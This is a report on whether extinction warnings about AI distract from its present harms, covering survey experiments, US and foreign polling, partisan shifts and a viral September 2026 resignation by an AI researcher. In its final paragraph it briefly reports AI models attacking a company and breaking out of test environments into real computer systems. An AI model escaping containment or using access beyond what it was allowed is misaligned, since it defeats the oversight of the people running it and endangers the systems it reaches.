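Critics have argued for years that extinction warnings draw attention away from harm that AI already does. In 2023 Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* called wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography the real threat. The magazine Noema warned that extinction warnings could distract regulators, the public and researchers. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk unconstructive. Lennard (2026) repeated the critics' argument in September 2026 in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, adding data centres and military AI to the neglected problems.

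Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people less concerned about its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all Americans except for 1,500 Britons in the second. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in content but not in style.

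Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests.

| Rating | Scale | First study | Second study | Third study |
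|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of them were true, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by chance.

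Only one number in the last three rows is negative, whereas all of them should be if extinction stories distracted people from present harms. That drop of 0.42, in the second study, narrowly missed significance, and the larger third study found a small rise instead. The other changes point towards more worry about present harms, perhaps because one alarming story about AI makes other dangers more believable too. Participants in every group also rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

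The experiments have limits that favour neither side. The "capability" question was muddled because it asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. When the third study used a scale from 1 to 10 for the same question about existential harm, the effect was 0.31, or 3% of the scale's length, compared with 6% on the shorter scale. It was no longer significant after correction. The participants were volunteers who take surveys for pay, and they answered straight after reading.

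A larger problem is extending the result from readers to institutions. Each participant saw only one kind of headline, so no story had to displace another. Front pages, foundation budgets and legislative calendars have limited room, and a story about extinction might push out one about wrongful arrests even if every reader could worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for funding and regulation. Hoes was similarly careful, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

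AlgorithmWatch's *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that politicians are the ones who get distracted. It describes one who repeated the industry leaders' warning about extinction, praised the companies' voluntary rules in the same speech, and pushed to weaken the European Union's AI Act a few months later. The example shows that a politician can both repeat the warning and oppose strict rules, but not that the warning led to the push for a weaker Act, which companies also sought on economic grounds. Other evidence from 2023 is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued after months of extinction warnings, also covered bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. The international summit at Bletchley Park, held days later, dealt mostly with extreme risks.

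The content studies limit how much news coverage of present harms could have been displaced by coverage of existential risk. Even if each of the 1,180 articles on existential risk replaced one on a present harm, the same sample still contained more than 15,000 articles on other harms. However, article counts don't measure prominence, and a few weeks of front-page coverage may matter more to a legislator than three years of coverage on inside pages.

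### Longer arguments and rival messages

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied a much longer exposure than reading five headlines, an hour-long event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher, then raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the same survey before and after.

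Respondents' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges and the median could only move by a whole range.

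The 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject moved most, raising their estimates by 12 points on average, and none of them lowered theirs. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. If this pattern holds more widely, *g*, the effect of coverage on concern, should shrink as the public becomes familiar with the arguments, and the first big wave of coverage should affect concern more than the second.

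However, this study is a weak basis for any numerical estimate. People who attend an evening talk with that title are unusual, and this audience's initial estimate was ten times the 5% median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey. The study had no comparison group. Some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers. The second survey came right after the event, so it does not show how long the opinions lasted.

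Trippenbach and colleagues, writing for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, think extinction is the wrong subject to lead with. They give three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth and so find fast AI progress unbelievable, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

To compare messages, the foundation surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw four messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last. The paper's abstract says that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in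 the paper's results it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them changed an opinion or led anyone to act. Even the lowest-ranked message may have some effect. With only three messages per theme, the wording of each can strongly affect the theme's score. One odd line about an AI therapist lowered the score of the mental health theme, which would otherwise have been around the middle. A high ranking also doesn't guarantee political pressure. In the foundation's focus groups, people cared deeply about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

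The 1983 television film *The Day After* helped put nuclear war on the political agenda, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that people shut out messages about death. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that people in 1983 remembered Hiroshima and the bombed cities of the Second World War, so the danger was not abstract to them. By that reasoning, a serious accident in which people lost control of an AI system could make extinction warnings far more effective than they were in October 2025.

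The ranking and the headline experiments are compatible. Extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of catastrophe, which is a change in concern, while Seismic asked which message would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative, which is closer to salience. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* similarly observes that people who protest against data centres in Britain object to water and power bills, noise and spoiled landscapes. But the essay questions whether pressure that comes and goes with such grievances can sustain broad rules on AI.

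### Do editors follow their audience?

Researchers have studied the effect of concern on coverage, *b* in the equations, much less. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) is one of the few direct tests for AI. It uses 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. Schiff used time-series models to estimate whether a week with unusually many messages from one group was also a busy week for another, allowing for each series' own trend.

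Public tweeting and *Times* coverage of AI seemed not to affect each other. When public tweeting was one standard deviation higher, the *Times* published 0.9% more articles on AI, and when the *Times* published more, public tweeting fell by 0.1%. Neither result was distinguishable from zero.

Calculations from the reported p-values indicate that the effect of the *Times* on tweeting was probably within about 1.5% of zero. The effect of tweeting on the *Times* could have been anything from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 9%. The data therefore nearly rule out a sizeable immediate effect of the newspaper on these users, but do not rule out that editors followed the users to some degree.

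The link between the *Times* and Congress was clearer. More articles were associated with 13% more congressional tweets about AI, and more congressional tweets with 8.5% more articles. Because the main models compare messages within the same week, they can't show whether reporters or politicians acted first. The results do suggest that reporters covering AI paid more attention to politicians than to the public, as one group of political scientists would expect.

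Schiff's study period ended three years before ChatGPT's release, and people who tweet with #AI are not representative of the general public. About a fifth of their tweets used words related to economic innovation, and only a twentieth used words related to ethics. The tweets measure interest in AI, much of it enthusiastic, rather than concern about it. The *Times* also relies largely on subscriptions, so it may try less hard to attract clicks than a free website does.

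In the American content study, right-leaning outlets ran stories about "woke" AI and left-leaning ones ran stories about racist algorithms. This is indirect evidence that outlets choose dangers that suit their readers, but journalists' and owners' own politics would produce the same pattern. A better test would be to find stories about AI risk that drew unexpectedly many readers by chance, for example because of a quiet news day, and check whether the outlets then ran more stories like them.

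If editors do not follow their audience at all, *b* is zero, and coverage and concern form a one-way chain instead of a loop.

### How large is the effect, and how long does it last?

Hoes and Gilardi's first and third studies give the best available estimate of how much coverage changes opinion. Five extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability for existential harm by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or 6% to 7% of the scale's length. The effect is real but small, and ordinary readers would have seen those headlines much more slowly. From 2022 to 2024, 2.8% of AI articles mentioned existential risk, so someone choosing AI articles at random would have read about 180 to find five that did, though during a surge in such coverage a single morning's reading might have been enough.

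Almost nothing is known about *d*, the persistence of concern. None of the experiments on AI messages described here reported interviewing people again weeks later, so they measure only the immediate effect of coverage on concern.

Without follow-up measurements, the lasting effect of headlines on concern is very uncertain. Suppose the headlines raise the rating by 0.28. If half of the increase persists each month, less than 0.01 remains after six months. If nine tenths persists, 0.15 remains. If people saw similar headlines every month, the increase would level off at 0.56 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, which is most of the scale's range. The second figure is hard to believe, so either concern fades faster than that or people react less as they see more headlines. Asking the same participants again after one month and after six would reduce the uncertainty far more than another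 large single-day experiment.

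## What does the public think about AI risk, and how much does it matter to voters?

About half of Americans feel more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while about one in eleven feels more excited than concerned. The longest series on this comes from the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give all six readings, as percentages of US adults:

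| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| Both equally | 45 | 46 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 37 |
| More excited | 18 | 15 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Almost all of the rise came between 2022 and 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. A change in the question's wording may explain some of it. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". If Pew dropped that wording between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the change coincided with the jump. An increase caused by new wording would be permanent, unlike one caused by a news story.

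With the monthly persistence of 0.9 used in the earlier examples, only about a third of a point of a 14-point rise would remain after three years. If the jump was real, then either concern fades much more slowly than that or something kept renewing it, such as further coverage or people's own experience with chatbots. Six readings are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

The total has been steady since 2023, but age groups show opposite trends. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026. Among those aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. A model that includes only average concern would not capture these changes.

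### How the question changes the answer

Six pollsters that recruit their respondents at random measured American opinion of AI in 2026. They include Pew, Gallup (*Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026), Quinnipiac University, and AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Quinnipiac ran two telephone polls and gave both releases the same title, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the March poll and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for the September one. The Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC survey.

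| Poll | Month | Negative answer | Middle answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March | 55% more harm than good | not offered | 34% more good than harm |
| Gallup | May | 39% more harm than good | 52% equal | 9% more good than harm |
| McClain and Park, for Pew | June | 52% more concerned | 37% equal | 9% more excited |
| Quinnipiac University | September | 53% more harm than good | not offered | 34% more good than harm |
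| Associated Press, for AP-NORC | September | 64% too fast | 27% about right | 8% too slow |

The other two pollsters also found more negative views than positive ones, according to Roser. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,320 adults in June and July, and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 in October. In the Ipsos survey, 17% said AI was "extremely bad" for society and 2% said "extremely good".

Offering a middle option in a poll question mainly reduces the number of positive answers. Gallup and Quinnipiac asked similar questions in the spring, but only Gallup let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. If the two polls were otherwise identical, removing that option would have moved 16 points to "more harm", 25 points to "more good" and 11 points to no opinion. More people in the middle would then lean towards AI than against it, so it would be a mistake to count them as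 half-worried. But the questions also differed in scope, since Gallup asked about society in general and Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives.

The choice of question also affects the trend. In Gallup's series, the share seeing more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then returned to 39% in 2026. Pew's share of concerned Americans also fell and then rose over those years, but by only two points each time. A modeller would therefore find opinion on AI much more volatile using Gallup's figures than using Pew's.

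Some of the recent change in Quinnipiac's polls came from people forming an opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. The share expecting more good fell by only four points, while the share without an opinion fell from 18% to 11%. By late September, after weeks of warnings about AI in the news, the results had hardly changed since March.

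Pew's question also makes people weigh concern against excitement. When Quinnipiac asked about them separately in March, 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, and 35% said they were very or somewhat excited. At least 15% must have been both. Among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 50% were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. The first group was also more excited, by 44% to 12%. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, likewise reports that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can be more worried about certain risks.

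Wording varies especially widely in polls on the speed of AI development. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five of them. The table gives the percentage of each group who said AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
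| Fox News | 23–26 January | Moving too quickly | 59 | 64 | 54 |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | Stop or slow down | 55 | 68 | 41 |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | Stop or slow down until safety can be evaluated | 77 | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Developing too fast | 64 | 76 | 54 |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Advancing too quickly | 71 | 82 | 59 |

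CBS and Quinnipiac offered almost the same four choices: stop, slow down, continue at the current pace or speed up. But Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated" to the first two. In its poll, 30% chose stopping, compared with 12% in the CBS poll, while the shares for slowing down differed by only four points. The condition probably makes a halt sound temporary and reasonable. The polls also recruited respondents differently and took place a week apart, so the wording may not explain the whole gap.

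In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Some of them may not expect AI to wipe out humanity, since even a one-in-a-hundred chance could make someone very concerned. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm, and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

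### Worry without priority

In May and June 2026, the magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters about AI extinction risk and their political priorities. According to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all the voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

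About 2% of voters both expected extinction and gave AI a high priority (the 27% minus the 25%), which is roughly 7% of those who expected extinction. Another 4% gave AI a high priority without expecting extinction, or about 5% of the 73% who did not expect it. Expecting extinction thus seems to have made almost no difference to whether a voter gave AI a high priority.

Rounding makes this comparison less certain. The 27% could be anything from 26.5% to 27.5%, and the 25% anything from 24.5% to 25.5%, so the overlap is between 1 and 3 points. If it is 1 point, about 4% of those who expected extinction ranked AI highly, compared with 7% of the others. If it is 3 points, about 11% of those who expected extinction did, compared with 4% of the others. The overlap is only about 60 people, so chance adds more uncertainty. Even if the overlap is 3 points, almost nine in ten voters who expected extinction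 named two other issues.

Voters who call extinction from AI likely but leave AI out of their top two issues may still care about it. Because they could pick only two, a voter who ranks AI third is counted the same as one who never thinks about it. Some may expect extinction in a distant century, or believe that no politician could prevent it. Others may have picked "likely" without much thought, since they may never have been asked about extinction before.

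Gallup's October 2026 survey on the midterm elections found that voters' top priorities were the economy, health care and the war with Iran (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports the same order, with half of registered voters rating the economy "extremely important" and half saying the same about health care. Immigration and crime were among the other leading concerns.

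Other pollsters produced similar rankings. Pew also found that the economy was the top issue, and that clear majorities of both parties' voters called the future of democracy very important (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll just before the election, 48% of registered voters named the cost of living as their top issue (Lange, 2026, *Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections*).

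In Punchbowl News's April survey, 93% of senior congressional staff expected inflation and living costs to be among voters' top three issues.

AI appears less salient when respondents can name fewer issues. The 6% who put AI in their top two issues falls between the 1% who volunteered technology as the country's top problem and the 35% in the survey that EconoTimes relayed. Many people seem to regard AI as one of several important issues, but very few as the most important. Modellers should use one of these measures consistently, because switching between them would look like a huge change in salience.

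People also tend to see AI as a bigger threat to other people's jobs than to their own. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. Both figures had risen since April 2025, from 56% and 21%. Voters who expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own have less reason to put it ahead of the price of food.

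Personal exposure to AI may make the issue matter more to voters. The Argument found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI was already most common. Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, compared AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that overturning *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. The comparison suggests that opinion can stay the same for years and then quickly begin to affect votes, although abortion had been a major political issue for decades and AI has not.

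### How the parties changed places

In Pew's 2021 and 2023 surveys, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* (2025). By June 2025 the parties were level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats concerned, according to Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). A year later, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were concerned, according to Roser.

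The gap in concern between Republicans and Democrats moved by about 22 points while national concern stayed at about 52%. If the parties are roughly equal in size, concern in 2023 was about 60% among Republicans and 45% among Democrats. It then fell by about 11 points in one party and rose by about 11 in the other, a change that only a model tracking the parties separately could show.

The parties differ more in the share who are very concerned about AI than in the share who are at least somewhat concerned. In a March Quinnipiac poll, 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans said they were very concerned, a gap of 21 points. When those who were somewhat concerned are included, the figures rise to 89% and 78%, and the gap narrows to 11 points. News reports that combine the two answers therefore make the parties look more alike than they are.

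Polls on the speed of AI development suggest that the gap between the parties grew during 2026. It was 10 points in the Fox News poll in January and between 22 and 27 points in the three autumn polls with results by party. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough. Republicans were still divided, and in three of the four polls a majority of them said AI was developing too fast.

The change of president in January 2025 is the most obvious explanation. Donald Trump favours rapid AI development, and voters often take their view of an unfamiliar issue from their own party's leaders. According to The Washington Times (2026), Republicans and Democrats had similar opinions of AI companies in 2024 but have since split. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) describes a related reversal. By February 2026, Democrats had become more doubtful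 than Republicans that the US government can regulate AI effectively.

However, trust in business fits this explanation less well. In Gallup's survey, Republicans remained the group most likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, but their trust fell from 41% to 35% in a year, more than any other political group's. The Associated Press also reports that few Americans think one party handles AI better than the other, although 67% disapprove of Trump's performance on it. Voters may therefore be dividing by party over AI before either party has gained an advantage on the issue.

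### Opinion outside the United States

Americans are among the more worried about AI, so a model fitted to American polls will usually overestimate initial concern elsewhere. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed in 2025. Pew's larger survey of 37 countries found that concern was most widespread in high-income countries and growing in some places (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). According to GovAI, people in China and India are often more positive about AI than those in the United States and Britain.

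British opinion resembles American opinion. In a survey that Euronews (2026) covered in May, 28% of the public thought AI was positive for the UK, compared with almost half of students. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 57% of the public in the same survey expected AI to cause widespread unemployment. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* says opinion across Western countries also leans negative, though many people hold mixed views.

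Answers in European polls also depend heavily on the question. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% of people surveyed in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland were worried about AI's effect on jobs. They also cite a 2025 summary of Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robotics at work positively, though 84% wanted the technology carefully managed to protect privacy and make workplace decisions transparent. The same people may hold both views, since someone can welcome a tool at work and still fear for other people's jobs.

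Evidence about how important people abroad consider AI is thin and inconsistent. In the five-country survey from June 2025, people ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, AI came ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry in a poll of richer and emerging countries by the research company Public First, according to GZERO Media (2026). AI may have become more important to people during that year, but the two polls can't establish a trend because the second covered many more countries, including India, Brazil and Nigeria, and compared AI with different issues.

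### Did fear of losing control fall by half?

Posts on online forums claim that the Seismic Foundation, the campaign group behind the five-country survey, found that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If this is correct, concern fell while AI systems were becoming more capable, and any model of AI opinion would have to change.

The foundation's publications do not support the claim. It surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the five countries only once, in June 2025. A single survey cannot measure a change over two years, so the earlier number would have to come from another poll, perhaps with different wording or in different countries. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the press release for the survey, does not list such a fall among its key findings. Its only 67% figure is the share of parents who would worry if their child developed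 a romantic relationship with an AI.

Trippenbach and colleagues, who include foundation staff, contradict the claim more directly. They write that concern about loss of control is "holding steady" at around 60% in various polls, citing the foundation's survey among others. They also mention polls that suggest concern about AI harms more generally has declined, which may be where the confusion began.

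Pollsters can easily produce a gap as large as the one between 67% and 36% without any change in opinion. Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that, among 1,509 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2025, 31% were extremely concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use", 27% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. The headline figure of 85% combines all three answers. Counting only the two stronger answers gives 58%, and counting only the strongest gives 31%. Respondents could choose from three degrees of concern but had only one answer for a lack of concern, apart from saying that they were unfamiliar with the topic.

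Poll results depend as much on the subject of the question as on the scale. In Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database that groups poll questions by topic, agreement averages 62% for concern about superintelligence and loss of control, 49% for concern about extinction or catastrophe, and 28% for questions about whether people perceive a risk of extinction. The questions come from different countries and years, so these averages are not strictly comparable.

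Without the exact questions, answer options and samples behind both numbers, there is no reason to treat the fall from 67% to 36% as a trend, because the two numbers may not measure the same thing. A modeller who treated it as one would probably conclude, perhaps wrongly, that people tire of warnings about AI.

### Why concern, salience and support for rules need separate variables

In polls, 52% of Americans are concerned about AI, but only 6% of voters put it in their top two issues. If political pressure is concern multiplied by salience, persuading every remaining American to worry would not quite double the pressure. Raising the 6% to 12% would double it with no change in concern. An event could therefore change how politicians behave without changing Pew's results, and a campaign that only makes people more worried may achieve little.

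In September, 86% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 73% were concerned about human survival. So at least 13% supported the standards without sharing that concern. They may have been thinking of fraud or unsafe products, or they may believe that any powerful industry needs an outside check.

Support also depends on the specific rule. The public overwhelmingly wants safety standards but opposes a ban on automation in most industries. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half thought the same about promoting innovation. Strong support for one measure doesn't establish support for another, even when both would slow AI development.

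In *Public Opinion and the Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. Support for slowing or banning advanced AI was higher among people who saw greater risks and people with more trust in government, and lower among those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself. Because the survey took place at one time, it can't show that a change in trust would change support, but it suggests that a model of the feedback system should include trust, as well as concern, as an influence on support.

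Democrats' views in 2026 partly tested this. Their concern had risen, which should increase support for restrictions, but their confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI had fallen, which should reduce it. They were still much more likely than Republicans to want development to slow down, so concern seems to have had the larger effect. The result might be different for a rule giving a federal agency in the Trump administration new powers over AI companies.

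## Why did a warning in September 2026 spread when earlier ones did not?

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, a leading AI company. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Better-known researchers had given similar warnings since 2023, but Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views by 10 September, and members of Congress were already calling for new rules.

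### The first five days

Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate, but he did not accuse either one of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He also argued that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to overtake them if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

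The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Stanciuc's summary is slightly stronger, describing the company as "not on a path to finding one". Small changes like this are one way a warning gets stronger as people repeat it.

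By that afternoon, politicians had joined in. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Democratic senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and that Democratic representative Ted Lieu renewed a proposal for an AI kill switch. Independent senator Bernie Sanders was arranging a briefing for colleagues. Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually stresses beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed.

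Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, calls this response bipartisan in a way that earlier ones were not. That is true, but Cruz is the only Republican whose reaction either article describes. For Sanders and Lieu, the warning was an opportunity to promote proposals they already had. Officials also reacted directly to the news, since they responded before any pollster could have measured voters' reactions.

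On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower AI development.

### From "hoax" to guardrails

President Trump's first response was fairly mild. On 13 September he played down the risks and rejected a slowdown but said guardrails could be added, according to Ingham's *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (2026).

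A day later Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy" (The Daily News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' claims 'conspiracy' against AI, data centers*, 2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) notes that Trump grouped the warnings with climate change and the Russia investigation, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and his podcast co-hosts had already suggested that the reaction was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. These statements gave Republican voters a partisan reason to dismiss the warnings.

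Trump then moved towards voluntary measures. On 29 September he said that he and AI company leaders had signed an accord that included internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its stated purpose was to keep America in the lead and "protect the interests" of Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The passages Fortune quotes from the announcement do not mention extinction or loss of control.

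In early November Trump told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the dangers were manageable, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). 凤凰网's *特朗普称AI风险可控 不介意设监管护栏但不愿落后中国* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, adds that he was willing to work with Democrats on safeguards if they did not leave the United States a distant second to China. It was unclear what kind of safeguards he would accept.

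Trump had already allowed for guardrails on 13 September, so his November interview was partly a return to an earlier position. The change looks larger if one compares the interview only with the "hoax" posts. It is also hard to attribute the change to fear of losing votes, because the interview came out after the midterm elections.

In a model, none of these statements counts as policy, because none put a binding rule on AI companies into force. They count as events that generate coverage and as signals that shape the opinions of a party's supporters.

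### How much further did Coxon's warning travel?

Lichtenberg compares Coxon's resignation with several earlier warnings.

| Warning | Date | Form | Reported views on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI | May 2023 | Left Google to speak freely, and gave a newspaper interview | No comparable figure |
| Jan Leike, a safety researcher at OpenAI | May 2024 | Resigned, saying that safety had come second to "shiny products" | 6.1 million |
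| Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team | February 2026 | Resigned, warning that "the world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| More than 1,100 employees of AI companies | July 2026 | Open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI development | No comparable figure |
| Jacob Coxon | September 2026 | Resigned | More than 100 million |

Fortune disclosed that its journalists used generative AI as a research tool for Lichtenberg's article and that an editor verified the information. Other reporters independently support the figure for Coxon, though their totals differ. *Behind the Curtain* gives 142 million, while Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* gives over 110 million for the resignation post. The higher number may include Coxon's other posts or come from a later count. The figures for Leike and Sharma come only from Lichtenberg's article,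 but they would have to be badly wrong to change the ranking. Even if Leike's true total were three times as high, Coxon's would still be more than five times larger.

These numbers count views on X, and one person who sees a post several times can add several. But Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, says the posts reached more than 100 million people, and Lichtenberg at one point writes of over 100 million accounts. If the average viewer saw Coxon's posts four times, 100 million views would mean 25 million people, many of them outside the United States.

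View counts have deeper problems as a measure of how far a warning spreads:

- They cover one platform. Hinton's warning reached people mainly through newspapers and television, so it has no number to compare, although it was major news.
- The platform's software decides which posts to show, and its rules change. Part of the difference between 2024 and 2026 could come from X instead of from the public.
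- News stories send people to the post. A high count may therefore be a result of press coverage as well as a cause of it.
- A view does not show that anyone read the post, believed it or became more worried.

The public may remember little of such an episode. About three weeks after Amodei's essay made national news, 83% of Americans did not know who he was, according to Navigator Research's October survey, *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026).

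### Three possible explanations

The public may have been more receptive than before because of disputes over data centres and a series of incidents with AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Support from Hubinger and other current staff may have made the warning more credible. Or Coxon may simply have been lucky, if a few early shares set off a self-reinforcing availability cascade.

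| Explanation | What it predicts | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|
| A primed public | Concern rose before September, and other warnings began to spread further too | Earlier polls, and the reach of many warnings over several years |
| Endorsement by serving staff | Views and news stories rose sharply after Hubinger's reply | Hourly counts, and an experiment that shows the post with or without the reply |
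| A chance cascade | Similar warnings met very different fates, depending on who shared them first | Records of who reposted each warning, and when |

Polls provide good evidence that Americans were uneasy before the warning. In March 2026, 47% expected AI's effects on society to be mostly or entirely negative and 16% expected them to be positive, according to YouGov (2026). The share telling Gallup that AI does more harm than good had risen by May. Lichtenberg cites three trackers in which a majority opposed data centres for the first time in February and March, and a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which 77% worried about higher electricity rates.

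The incidents with AI agents seem more relevant to Coxon's argument than electricity bills do. In July, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic each announced during the summer that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. When Coxon wrote that AI would soon be able to "hack anything", readers had recent examples that Leike's readers in 2024 lacked.

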